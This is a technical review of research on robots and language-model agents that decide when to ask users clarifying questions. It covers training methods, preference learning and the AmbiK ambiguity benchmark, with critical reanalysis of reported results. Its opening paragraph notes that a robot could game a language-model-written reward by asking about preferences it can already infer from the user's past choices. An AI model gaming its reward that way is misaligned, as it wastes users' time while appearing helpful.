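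Rewarding a household robot for useful questions could train it to ask about preferences it can already infer from the user's past choices. In Ask-to-Act, the user's past gives no information about which cup she wants, so the robot has to ask or guess. Suppose instead that the robot has seen its user choose the ceramic mug on 30 mornings. A language model that writes the reward from a description of the room would still find two mugs and list "Is it the ceramic mug?" as a useful question, so the robot would earn a point for asking it. To prevent this, the reward would have to take the user's history into account as well as the room.

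### A teacher that knows the preferences

Patel and colleagues' test, ADAPT, is a text-based kitchen that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues later used to test REVOIR. It has eight breakfast tasks and 16 invented users, each with about 14 preferences, of which five or six matter in a typical task. A language model plays the user and can answer open questions such as "How would you like your eggs cooked?" Short programs check whether the finished breakfast satisfies each preference.

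The training method, Reflection-DPO, uses two language models of the same kind, a teacher and a student. Only the teacher is given the user's preferences.

1. The student works through a task as well as it can.
2. At every step the teacher names the action it would take.
3. Where the two disagree, the student sees both actions and writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice.
4. The system measures how much the question helps: gain = P(teacher's action | history and question) − P(teacher's action | history), where both probabilities are the student's.
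5. If the gain is above a threshold, the system records the question as the right move. If it is not, the system records the teacher's action, provided the student considers it nearly as likely as its own. Otherwise it discards the case.
6. Training then makes the recorded move more likely than what the student did, while keeping the model close to its original state. This last step is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

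With two mugs on the counter, the student might reach for the glass one while the teacher, which is given this user's preferences, takes the ceramic one. If the student only copied the teacher, it would learn to take ceramic mugs, which would be wrong for the next user. Asking "Which mug would you like?" works for both users. Patel and colleagues found that a student trained only on the teacher's actions satisfied 16.5% of new users' preferences, about half as many as before training.

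These are the results for users who did not appear in training:

| Planner | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Untrained, told to reason before acting | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO satisfied 44.1% of the preferences of users from training, and did almost as well with new users. It had therefore learned how to find out what people want, rather than just memorising the tastes of the twelve users it was trained on. It also asked more questions when more preferences applied to the task.

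Reflection-DPO satisfied 6.1 percentage points more of the preferences than the best untrained planner, but the user had to answer seven more questions at each breakfast. With five or six relevant preferences per task, the gain is about one more satisfied preference every three breakfasts. Few people would answer about twenty extra questions to have one more preference satisfied. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method asks more than it needs to because it puts no penalty on questions.

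Better questions would not have closed the whole gap either. The teacher had access to every preference and still failed to satisfy a third of them, sometimes because it fetched the butter and toasted the bread but did not spread the butter on the toast.

In this kitchen, REVOIR did better than a planner trained to ask, and it asked far fewer questions. This is evidence against learning the balance between asking and acting from examples, at least when the examples include no penalty for asking. A version of Reflection-DPO with such a penalty might do better, but Patel and colleagues leave that to future work.

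### Agents with a limited number of questions

In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller agents in a text-based household. Each request names an object but leaves out some details. Some requests omit where the object should go, others omit how many the user wants and whether to clean, heat or cool them, and others omit all of this. The agent can type a physical command or ask a question in its own words, which a separate language model answers from a private list of facts about the task. The agent may ask up to eight questions and take up to 50 physical steps, within a total of 60 decisions.

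The limit of eight questions discourages the agent from wasting them. Questions also count as decisions, but this barely constrains the agent, which can ask all eight, take all 50 steps and still have two decisions left.

In training, the agent first learned to imitate successful runs by a much larger language model, then practised in the household and learned from reward. An agent with about five million parameters, a hundredth the size of the Ask-to-Act robot's model, completed 74.4% of 134 test tasks, compared with 67.9% for the large model it had imitated.

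In the second stage, the reward depended only on what the agent's actions achieved, not on the quality of its questions. A similar reward had left the Ask-to-Act robot performing near chance. The ZeroHero agent may have done better because it could already complete half of its validation tasks when this stage began, which gave it many successes to learn from. Rewarding each question may matter most for an agent that starts with no examples of asking well.

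More supervision of the agent's language didn't help. When Sorokin and colleagues kept showing the agent the large model's wording during the second stage, it completed 83.3% of validation tasks, compared with 93.3% when they didn't. This is a difference of only six tasks out of 60.

Sorokin and colleagues did not measure whether the agent asked for the information that was missing. The agent could also ask where an object was or how to heat it, so some of its success may come from getting such facts from the user. In a real home, that would be a poor use of the user's time, since the robot could open the cupboard itself.

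### Comparing asking with going ahead

A question can come before a success without having caused it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, deal with this by running the same situation several times. In some runs the agent asks about a chosen detail, such as a travel date, and in others it goes ahead as it normally would. The difference estimates what the question is worth to this particular agent:

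value of a question = average result after asking − average result after going ahead

A second, smaller model learns to predict this difference, and the deployed agent asks only if the prediction is above zero. The task-performing agent learns from the same runs. The value of asking can change during training, because the agent gains nothing from asking if it ignores the answer, and gains less once it guesses well. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the predictions partway through training, average scores fell by between 1.3 and 6.7 points across six settings.

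CLEAT was tested on software agents that did tasks such as booking travel and handling customer requests. It had the best average score in all ten settings, ahead of a method that adapted Dong and colleagues' value-of-information rule. In the travel task it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative.

None of the ten settings involved a robot. In a simulator, CLEAT could repeat the coffee task many times, with and without asking about the mug. A robot in a real kitchen can't repeat the same situation with the same user, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that live interactions make this kind of training difficult.

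### Models that move the arm directly

The agents described so far choose a named action and leave the movement to other software. Some newer models turn camera images and words directly into arm movements, and most of them carry out instructions without asking questions. In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added the ability to ask. They first trained a small vision-language model on 1,150 written dialogues to signal whether an instruction was ambiguous and whether to act or refuse. They then trained a separate movement model on 410 demonstrations that people gave by remote control.

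The researchers had to train the language model first, then freeze it while they trained the movement model and the link between the two. When they let the movement training change even part of the language model, it could no longer ask questions at all, and the robot failed every trial. A manufacturer that fine-tunes a conversational model to control an arm could therefore remove its ability to ask questions without intending to.

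The robot arm attempted 11 tasks 20 times each, including "Pour the water from the cup onto the plate" with a choice of red, green and white cups. It succeeded in 82.7% of trials. A leading movement model that received the clear version of each order succeeded in 79.1%, so starting from an ambiguous order and asking did not lower the robot's success rate. But every order in the main test was ambiguous, so a robot that always asked would have done just as well. The trials don't show whether this one would act without asking when only one cup was on the table.

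### Simulated users and real ones

All the agents trained in simulation practised on simulated users who are easier to deal with than people. The Ask-to-Act user knows exactly which cup it wants and can say whether it is on the sofa. A real user may have forgotten where she left the cup, or may call it "the nice one". If people answered each yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, three answers in a row would all be right only 86% of the time. A robot trained only on correct answers has had no incentive to learn to question them.

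The permitted questions also shape what the robot learns. If a user is equally likely to want any of four cups that differ only in colour, asking about one colour at a time takes 2.25 questions on average, while asking "Which cup?" takes one. Ramrakhya and colleagues restricted the questions because open ones are hard to score automatically and fixed forms let them prepare the answers and rewards before training. They expect rewards written by a language model to be less accurate without such restrictions. CLEAT is similarly limited because a fixed part of the system supplies the details it can ask about and words the questions. Patel and colleagues and Sorokin and colleagues let the robot word its questions freely, but a language model still answers them.

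The designers still have to set the penalty for each question, and how readily the Ask-to-Act robot asks depends on the 0.05 they chose. It would ask as readily when its user was putting a baby to sleep as when she was standing beside it. Pu and colleagues' software agent, by contrast, asked less when its prompt described a busy user, without being retrained.

A designer could vary the penalty for asking a question during training and state it in the robot's instructions, so that each household could set its own. ZeroHero comes closest to this, because its prompt includes the number of questions the agent has left. A user could in principle set the starting number to two instead of eight. But its agents always started with eight in training, so nobody knows whether an agent given only two questions would save them for the choices that matter.

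## Learning a user's preferences in one conversation and then acting on them

For a single coffee, asking "Which mug?" was not worthwhile, since the answer had a benefit of 0.4 and the question had a penalty of 0.5. If the user drinks coffee every morning and her answer stays true, it adds another 0.4 each day. The total benefit exceeds the penalty by the second morning and reaches 4 after ten mornings. A robot with a memory should therefore ask about many small things that a robot without one should guess.

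One answer can also guide a robot through different kinds of orders. If a user says they want cold drinks even with hot food, the robot can use that answer to choose a drink for lunch, for dinner or on a winter evening. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) applies this idea in CLIPR (Conversational Learning for Inferring Preferences and Reasoning), a system that holds one conversation with the user, records what it learns as a short list of rules, and then acts on them. Ivanova and colleagues, by contrast, expect a good robot to ask every time a task depends on a preference.

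### From a conversation to a list of rules

CLIPR's basic version consists of the first four steps below. Adaptive CLIPR adds the other three.

1. A language model reads sample scenarios, each with a scene, an order and some possible actions, but not the right action. One offers iced green tea, hot coffee, sparkling water and orange juice to go with a sandwich. From these the model works out which preferences the orders leave open.
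2. It asks the user about them in at most 15 messages, and stops early if it judges that it has learned enough.
3. It turns the conversation into numbered rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold; never hot".
4. For each new order, the model receives the rules, the scene and the possible actions, and picks one action.
5. After each batch of orders, the system compares its accuracy with that of recent batches. It goes back to the user if average accuracy − latest accuracy > 1.5 × the standard deviation of the recent accuracies.
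6. The model then reads the recent failures, asks the user one question about them, decides whether her answer calls for a change, and if so rewrites the rules.
7. The system reruns the orders it has already handled under the new rules, and keeps the new rules only if its accuracy on those orders has not fallen.

Suppose a robot works in batches of five and gets 5, 4, 5 and 4 orders right. Its average is 90% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, so it asks again if a batch falls below 75%, which means three right or fewer. Because the test detects only a fall in accuracy, a robot that got exactly three right in every batch would never ask, although it would be wrong 40% of the time.

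The paper's worked examples show how rules can be wrong or misapplied. In one, a user says that she is on a diet but likes sweet things, so she prefers fruit to chips. One of the model's rules tells the robot to choose the least sweet option when only indulgent snacks are available. Unless she said something else later in the conversation, this rule is the opposite of her taste. In another example, the rules forbid caffeine after lunch, and the user asks for a drink at three in the afternoon, when the choice is iced tea, hot coffee or cola. The model chooses the iced tea, calling it "non-caffeinated style", and rates its confidence at nine out of ten. Tea normally contains caffeine, so none of the three drinks fits the rules. CLIPR has to choose one anyway, because it goes back to the user only after its accuracy has dropped.

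The user can at least read and correct such rules, as with the preferences that Xu and colleagues had their models write down. A household could probably also keep its rules when the manufacturer replaces the robot's language model. Hyk and Saisubramanian gave each of five language models the rules that the others had learned. Many of these rules worked well, and some worked better than the model's own, though the results varied with the dataset and the pair of models.

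### GATE and CIPHER

The two methods that Hyk and Saisubramanian treat as CLIPR's main rivals come from outside robotics. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, proposed GATE, short for generative active task elicitation. A language model interviews the user, and the transcript of the interview then goes into the prompt whenever the model has to predict what she would choose. The model can ask open questions, yes-or-no questions, or for her verdict on examples it makes up. A good interview, in their terms, keeps this sum low:

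α × cost to the user + β × disagreement with her choices

The burden on her is time and mental effort, and α and β set how much each counts. The trade-off is much the same as in the value-of-information rule, but for a whole conversation.

Li and colleagues tested GATE on 388 people's opinions about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person spent five minutes on an interview or an alternative, such as writing a paragraph about their preferences. They then judged new cases, and the researchers compared these judgments with GPT-4's predictions. The predictions were better after interviews than after written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and interviews with yes-or-no questions led to better predictions in all three areas. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing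 the paragraph.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method for writing assistants that learns from the user's corrections instead of from questions. When the user edits a draft, a language model infers the preference behind the edit and stores it with a numerical summary of the document. For the next document, the system finds the most similar past ones, merges their stored preferences into one description and follows it when writing. Over 200 documents with a simulated user, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

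Hyk and Saisubramanian adapted CIPHER to household instructions. When the model picks the wrong action, the user explains what she wanted. After a set number of explanations, the model instead infers her preference from the wrong choice and the right one.

### Results with simulated users

The first tests used three collections of written household scenarios, with one invented user for each. The AmbiK collection has 373 tasks that depend on a preference. The people who labelled them had different tastes, so Hyk and Saisubramanian replaced the labels with the choices of one invented user, who follows 57 rules, such as preferring ceramic to plastic or choosing lasagna when the order mentions pasta.

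For Housekeep, the tidying test, the user's favourite storage place for each kind of object was the one its human judges had accepted most often. The model chose among eight places, and only the favourite counted as right. The mobile-manipulation collection has 309 ambiguous orders from the data behind KnowNo's kitchen tests, and its user ranks the options. For soda, she prefers Coke, then Pepsi, then Sprite, then orange soda, and takes the first one available.

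The table shows the share of right choices, averaged over five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

| Method | What it knows about the user | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive CLIPR | Rules from a conversation, revised after drops | 84.6% | 42.5% | 67.1% |
| CLIPR | Rules from a conversation | 82.6% | 41.6% | 66.3% |
| Answered examples | Sample scenarios with her choices | 82.4% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
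| TidyBot's method | Rules summarised from her choices | 78.6% | 35.8% | 31.6% |
| CIPHER | Preferences inferred from corrections | 71.7% | 42.1% | 58.4% |
| GATE | Transcript of a 15-question interview | 62.3% | 31.4% | 58.8% |
| Guessing | Nothing | 50.2% | 26.9% | 33.8% |

The guessing model on AmbiK was right half the time. It saw the same options but had no information about the user, so it relied on what people in general might want. A more capable model would probably not guess much better, because the five models differ considerably in ability but the standard deviation of their guessing scores was only 1.9 percentage points.

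On AmbiK, a conversation and a set of answered examples in the prompt each removed about 65% of the guessing model's errors, while CIPHER removed about 43% and GATE about a quarter. The conversation mattered more for mobile manipulation, where answered examples were no better than guessing. This is probably because an example shows only which drink the user preferred from one particular selection, while a question can reveal the whole ranking. On Housekeep, CLIPR and CIPHER had about the same accuracy, and both were wrong more often than right. The invented user there has a favourite place for each kind of object, so 15 messages could cover only a fraction of her preferences.

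GATE scored 20 points below CLIPR on AmbiK when both could ask the same number of questions. CLIPR's written rules could explain the gap, since the models of Xu and colleagues planned better when they stated the user's preference before acting on it. The questions could also explain it, because GATE is prompted to favor breadth over depth, while CLIPR is prompted to ask focused questions about the sample tasks. Hyk and Saisubramanian did not test CLIPR's questions without its rules, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

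The simulated users also suit CLIPR unusually well, because CLIPR outputs a list of short rules, and short rules and rankings generated nearly all the right answers in AmbiK and mobile manipulation. A real person's choices may not follow any list of rules that anyone could write down.

These scores allow a rough comparison with asking every time, using the earlier penalties of 0.5 for a question and 1 for a wrong choice and assuming the user always answers correctly.

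| Policy on AmbiK's preference tasks | Expected loss per order |
|---|---|
| Ask every time | 0.50 |
| Guess every time | 0.50 |
| CLIPR, with 15 questions spread over 300 orders | 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.20 |

With these values, one conversation is clearly the best policy. But CLIPR is still wrong about one time in six, so asking every time is better once the penalty for a wrong choice exceeds about 2.7. Choosing the wrong mug is rarely that serious, but choosing wrongly between dairy and non-dairy milk may be.

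Adaptive CLIPR gained at most two points over the basic version in these tests, where the first conversation had usually gone well. It helped more when that conversation had failed. Hyk and Saisubramanian tested this by starting it with either no rules or rules opposite to what the user wanted. Both times it became significantly more accurate than a system that started the same way but could not ask again, although it recovered less from the false rules than from having none. In theory, a robot that is wrong at a constant rate never detects a drop in accuracy and so never asks again, but chance variation between batches may have been enough to trigger a question.

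They also had a person give deliberately misleading answers to test whether the last step would reject bad rules. It accepted only 2 of 60 proposed changes. Accuracy was 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points higher than without this step.

### KitchenAmbig and the study with 30 people

For a test with real people, Hyk and Saisubramanian wrote a smaller set of scenarios called KitchenAmbig. It has 55 test items, each with a description of the scene, an order, a list of possible actions and one correct action. Fourteen items are familiar, which means they resemble the scenarios the system learns from. The other 41 are shifted. Some of these keep the same actions but change who is present or the time of day, others introduce new objects or diets, and others are set outside the kitchen. All the items draw on the same seven preference dimensions, such as hot or cold drinks and indulgent or healthy food.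 A separate set of 15 familiar scenarios guides the questions.

Thirty people aged 18 to 30 each used Adaptive CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER in random order. Adaptive CLIPR and GATE could ask up to five open questions at the start, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the choices. The table shows these results next to those from tests with a simulated user. The simulated tests used the basic version of CLIPR instead of the adaptive one and gave GATE 15 questions, and their scores are averages over four models.

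| Method | Familiar items, 30 people | Shifted items, 30 people | Familiar items, simulated user | Shifted items, simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 87.3% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| GATE | 69.5% | 85.3% | 100% | 96.3% |
| CIPHER | 61.4% | 80.5% | 75.0% | 92.7% |
| Guessing | – | – | 55.4% | 78.7% |

In the human study, CLIPR's lead over both CIPHER and GATE was statistically significant on the familiar items. On the shifted items, which test whether preferences carry over, CLIPR was significantly better than CIPHER but not GATE. A raw transcript of five answers did about as well on the shifted items as a list of rules.

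CLIPR had an advantage over GATE in this comparison. It worked in batches of five and could ask again if its accuracy dropped, which required knowing how many of its choices had been right. GATE could ask questions only in the opening interview. When GATE asked the simulated user three times as many questions, it made no mistakes on the familiar items, so its weaker result with people may come from the short interview as well as from the way it stores the answers.

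Participants rated CLIPR as less effort and less frustrating than the other two. Hyk and Saisubramanian present these ratings only as a chart, so it is hard to say how large the difference was. The comparison with CIPHER is easy to understand, since explaining a robot's mistakes is more tiring than answering a few questions at the start. Hyk and Saisubramanian also report that CLIPR needed up to 96% fewer calls to the language model than CIPHER, though this reduces computing rather than the user's time.

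It is unclear whose preferences the participants expressed. Hyk and Saisubramanian write that the system asked people about "their kitchen preferences", and that 93.8% agreed that CLIPR's rules matched their true preferences. No whole number out of 30 people gives 93.8%, so this figure must be calculated from some other total. They also say they used a fixed preference profile across all methods, so that changes of mind would not affect the comparison. This could mean that they recorded each person's preferences once, or that they gave everybody the same profile to act out. The appendix includes detailed instructions for the simulated user but none for the participants.

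Each KitchenAmbig item has a single correct action. People with different tastes would need different answer keys, so this suggests that the participants all worked from the same preference profile. If so, the study shows that CLIPR can extract preferences people have just read, which is easier than finding out preferences they have never put into words.

The sample also limits the study. With 14 familiar items, one item changes a participant's score by about seven percentage points. No participants were over 30, although older people who need help at home are among the most likely owners of a household robot.

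### Why the shifted items were no harder

In the study with people, all three methods scored higher on the shifted items than on the familiar ones, which is odd for a test of whether preferences carry over to new situations. The scores were higher largely because the shifted items were easier to guess. A model with no information about the user got 78.7% of them right, compared with 55.4% of the familiar ones. Most people want a cold drink on a hot day, for example, so a language model can choose one without asking the user.

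The share of the guessing model's errors that each method removed is therefore a more informative measure. With real people, CLIPR removed about 64% of these errors on familiar items but only 40% on shifted ones, a drop obscured by the high raw score on shifted items. With the simulated user, it removed nearly 90% on both kinds of item. The calculation for real people is rough, because the guessing scores come from four models and the human study used one. KitchenAmbig does not settle whether preferences transfer less well when they come from a person.

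The shifted items also don't test the hardest kind of transfer, to preferences that the conversation never covered. Each item depends on a preference dimension that the sample scenarios had already raised, so the system always had a reason to ask about it. A user at home will eventually give an order that depends on some other preference, such as which plants to water first. CLIPR has no rule for such an order, so it would guess. If it guessed wrong but handled 49 other orders correctly, its accuracy would barely fall.

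Every test item also lists the possible actions, including the correct one. A kitchen robot has to generate the possible actions itself, and a rule that favors the ceramic mug won't help if the robot's planner never generates an action that uses it.

### When the user changes her mind

Hyk and Saisubramanian acknowledge that CLIPR assumes fairly stable preferences, and the value of remembering an answer depends heavily on that stability. Suppose the user has a 5% chance each morning of switching to the other mug for good, and a guess would still be right 60% of the time. If the robot keeps relying on her first answer, the expected number of mistakes avoided over ten mornings falls from 4 to about 2. With a 10% chance each morning, it falls to 0.5, which is just enough to offset the burden of asking the question.

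In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user's preferences change. Forty simulated users gave orders such as "Could you bring me my favorite drink?" They were given unusual tastes so that common sense would not help the agent. The agent first learned each user's preferences over 30 scenarios and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent go through the learning scenarios again and tested it a second time.

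| What the agent could learn from | Success before the change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as it had no memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than one that remembered nothing. Its notes on every user made every order seem clear, so it stopped asking. Liang, Kruk and colleagues also prove that, in their model, an agent that never learns from corrections keeps making mistakes for as long as it works, while one that updates its memory after the first error makes only about one mistake per change.

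Corrections were more useful than questions even before anything had changed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly found that corrections that take little effort can replace questions within a single task. But an agent that relies on corrections alone has to make mistakes before it can learn, and in the early scenarios it made far more of them than the agents that asked.

Adaptive CLIPR learns from its mistakes, so it would detect the switch to a new mug, but the final check that protected it from misleading answers could also make it reject a sincere change of mind. Suppose the user has drunk from the ceramic mug on 20 mornings and switches to the glass one. After choosing the wrong mug on five mornings, the robot asks her, she says she now prefers glass, and the model rewrites the rule. The system then tests both rules on all 25 coffees. The old rule gets about 20 right and the new one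 about 5, so the system rejects the new rule. If it keeps the old mornings as evidence, it will go on rejecting that rule until she has drunk from the glass mug as often as from the ceramic one. None of the tests would have revealed this, since each simulated user kept the same preferences throughout.

Without the check, the robot could make the opposite mistake and treat an exception as a new preference. The user may take the glass mug once because the ceramic one is in the dishwasher, and a robot that changed its rule that day would be wrong the next. *AdaHome* (2026), a smart-home assistant that runs on small language models, was designed with this trade-off in mind. Its tests include users who keep to a routine, users who depart from it once and then return, and users whose preferences change. Even following a routine is not trivial for a small model. A comparison system that simply looked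 up similar past interactions was right in only 52.5% of the cases where the user had wanted the same thing every time.

A robot also needs feedback to notice a change. CLIPR's test for a drop in accuracy depends on whether each action was right, which the answer key supplied in the experiments. At home, the user would have to comment on every drink and plate, or the robot would have to treat silence as approval. If it treated silence as approval, it would count the wrong mug as correct whenever the user put up with it, and its measured accuracy would stay high.

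### Exceptions that nobody mentions beforehand

In a single conversation, users can state only the preferences they think of at the time. In the GATE study, one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu" when shown it. In that part of the study, the model's predictions were slightly worse when it had the paragraphs people wrote about their preferences than when it had no information, though the difference may be due to chance. By contrast, the simulated user for KitchenAmbig has a complete profile and is instructed not to invent preferences missing from it.

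Preferences also have exceptions that people rarely list in advance. Liang, Kruk and colleagues describe a user called Kate who truthfully says that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day, the agent applies this too widely and brings her a Coke when she is sleepy. Kate then mentions for the first time that she prefers tea when she is sleepy.

Gao and colleagues compared CIPHER with a method that learned a single general preference from the first few documents and applied it to all the rest, much as a robot might after one conversation. The simulated user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia articles but playful storytelling for news. For summaries, this method led to 35% more editing than learning nothing, although the three runs varied widely. For emails, where the user's preferences differed less between kinds of email, it led to 21% less editing. Updating the general preference after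 every document still led to 20% more editing of summaries than learning nothing. CIPHER did better because it kept separate preferences for different kinds of document.

CLIPR's rules can include conditions, such as no caffeine after lunch, but only if they come up in the conversation. Hyk and Saisubramanian leave more complex conditional preferences and rules with confidence estimates to future work.

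A robot could instead ask its questions over several days, as they become relevant. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that decides each hour whether to help immediately or first ask the user what she is trying to do or what help she needs. It stores her answers and the results of its actions for use on later days. In simulated homes with ten simulated people, versions that could ask gave more accurate help than those that always acted on what they inferred, and their performance was generally steadier, especially when the person or the home changed from one day to the next. The user does not need to foresee every exception, because the robot can ask about tea the first time she orders it, but she then has to answer while she waits for her tea.

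## AmbiK, a test of whether models notice ambiguity in the kitchen

These approaches all fail if the robot doesn't notice that it has a choice. KnowNo asks about the mug only if its prediction set includes both mugs. A robot that is certain the user means the glass mug will assign no value to asking, even if it is wrong. But a robot that sees a choice in every order will ask about things that are obvious.

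AmbiK uses 1,000 pairs of kitchen orders to test whether models notice ambiguity. The two orders in each pair share a scene and differ by a few words that make one order clear and the other ambiguous. Comparing a robot's responses to both orders shows whether it noticed the ambiguity, because a robot could handle every ambiguous order well by always asking, or every clear order well by never asking.

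### Building the pairs

Ivanova and colleagues first listed more than 750 foods and kitchen items and grouped similar ones together, such as different kinds of yogurt. For each scene, they randomly drew two to five food groups and two to five kitchen-item groups, then took several things from each. Similar objects therefore tend to appear together, so an order can fit more than one of them. Every kitchen also has a fridge, an oven, a table, a microwave, a dishwasher, a sink and a tea kettle. The average scene has about 23 objects.

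The language model Mistral then wrote a clear task for each scene. ChatGPT rewrote each task three times, once for each type of ambiguity (preferences, common sense and safety). For preferences and common sense, it was instructed to change as few words as possible. ChatGPT also wrote a question and an answer that would resolve the ambiguity. Three members of the team checked the results, kept the most natural of the three versions and corrected mistakes. They agreed more than 95% of the time.

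Preferences make up 42% of the pairs, common sense 42.5% and safety 15.5%. These shares are a poor guide to how often each type comes up in a real kitchen. Safety cases were the hardest to collect, so annotators were told to choose the safety version whenever it sounded adequate, even if they liked the preference version better.

This is one complete entry, slightly shortened:

| Field | Content |
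|---|---|
| Scene | Plastic food storage container, glass food storage container, five kinds of pie, muesli, cornflakes, honey |
| Clear order | Fill the glass food storage container with honey for convenient storage |
| Clear order, reworded | Robot, please fill the glass container with honey for storage |
| Ambiguous order | Fill the food storage container with honey |
| Type | Preferences |
| Real alternatives | Plastic container, glass container |
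| Clarifying question | Which type of container to use |
| Answer | The glass one |
| Plan | Find the container, find the honey, open it, pour until the container is full, close the honey |
| Where the ambiguity starts | First step |
| Keyword for the intended action | "glass" |
| Answers that count as right in calibration | Either container |

The keyword lets a program do the scoring by looking for "glass" in the action the model proposes. Keywords can be parts of words, so "heat" also matches "preheat", and an entry can list words that must not appear. This method is quick and consistent but crude, because an action that moved the glass container out of the way would also contain the right word.

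### Five methods on four models

Ivanova and colleagues tested three methods that use conformal prediction: KnowNo; LAP, which also scores whether each option is feasible; and LofreeCP, which counts repeated answers instead of reading probabilities. They also tested two simple methods in which the model proposes a single action. In one, the model then labels the action "Certain" or "Uncertain". In the other, it never asks the user. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

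They calibrated the conformal methods on 100 tasks, half of them clear, with a target success level of 80%. They then tested all five methods on 800 other tasks. Each prompt contained the scene, the order, any earlier steps of the plan and a description of the next step, so the model didn't have to find the point in the plan where the choice arises. A real planner would have to.

The table shows how often the conformal methods led to a question for the user. In each cell, the first figure is for clear orders and the second is for preference orders, where a good robot should always ask.

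| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 58% / 56% | 52% / 50% |
| LAP | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 8% / 8% |
| LofreeCP | 34% / 24% | 22% / 18% | 100% / 99% | 75% / 77% |

Half of these combinations either never asked or almost always asked. The rest asked some of the time, but not at the right times. Only LofreeCP with Llama-3-8B asked more often about preferences than about clear orders, and the difference was two percentage points, about as good as asking at random.

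Ivanova and colleagues attribute the low help rates, especially those of the GPT models, to overconfidence. These models give one option a much higher score than the others, so the prediction set usually contains only that option. The sample outputs suggest that empty prediction sets are another cause. The paper prints the options that the three methods kept for three randomly chosen pairs with GPT-3.5. Of these 18 prediction sets, 12 are empty, including eight of the nine for ambiguous orders.

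In Ren and colleagues' design of KnowNo, the robot asks whenever its set doesn't contain exactly one option. The AmbiK experiment counts a question only when the set contains more than one, so a robot with no options left counts as not asking. If the order is clear, that robot is credited with correctly not asking, although it has no action to take. Some of the zeros in the table may therefore come from robots that had no options left rather than robots that were overconfident. KnowNo's prompt in this experiment also left out the fifth option, "an option not listed here", which in the original design lets the model signal that none of its ideas is right.

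### Telling the two orders apart

The most direct measure of whether a method notices ambiguity is the share of pairs in which its prediction set was larger for the ambiguous order than for the clear one. Ivanova and colleagues write that no method except LofreeCP reached 10%, but their results table shows higher figures for KnowNo and LAP. KnowNo's share was 27% with GPT-3.5, 16% with GPT-4, 29% with Llama-2-7B and 40% with Llama-3-8B. LAP passed 10% with three of the four models. LofreeCP had the highest share, 44%, with Llama-3-8B.

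Even the figures in the table are poor, and they are hard to reconcile with the help rates. If the set for the clear order contains at least one option, a larger set for the ambiguous order must contain at least two, which makes the robot ask. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 should therefore have asked about at least 27% of the ambiguous orders, but its reported help rate is zero.

A possible explanation is that the count includes pairs in which the clear order produced an empty set and the ambiguous one produced a single option. LAP did this in one of the printed examples, offering no action when the user wanted sliced fruit in "the glass food storage container" and one action when the user said only "the food storage container". A robot that does this gets stuck on the clear order and acts on the ambiguous one without noticing the ambiguity.

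The sets also had the wrong contents. For preference orders with a choice between objects, Ivanova and colleagues compared each set with the real alternatives, such as the two containers. The overlap was below 20% for every method and usually zero. A set with just one of the two containers would overlap by 50%, so most sets probably contained neither.

### The simple prompt and the user's intent

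The next table shows how much of the user's intent each method covered, measured as the share of the intended action's keywords that appeared in the options the method kept. The first figure is again for clear orders and the second for preference orders.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 28% / 6% | 9% / 2% | 32% / 32% | 36% / 17% |
| LAP | 2% / 1% | 8% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 29% / 13% |
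| LofreeCP | 18% / 15% | 14% / 12% | 53% / 47% | 44% / 29% |
| "Certain" or "Uncertain" | 69% / 34% | 69% / 33% | 87% / 22% | 58% / 62% |

The simple prompt did best on clear orders with every model, and on preference orders with every model except Llama-2-7B. The result is surprising because the prompt produces only one action, while the conformal methods may keep several. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a model's internal probabilities are a poor guide to its uncertainty, as earlier research had suggested.

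But the simple prompt was only better at choosing an action, and it rarely noticed ambiguity. Its label changed from "Certain" for the clear order to "Uncertain" for the ambiguous one in 4% of pairs with GPT-3.5, 3% with GPT-4, 17% with Llama-2-7B and none with Llama-3-8B. A household robot that used it would usually pour into one of the mugs without asking which one the user meant.

The method that never asks scored zero everywhere, almost certainly because of how it was scored. The result therefore can't support Ivanova and colleagues' conclusion that relying on a model's best guess is not enough. Both simple methods use the same prompt to propose an action, so their proposals should be about equally good. Yet with GPT-3.5, the other simple method covered 69% of the intent on clear orders, while the one that never asks covered none.

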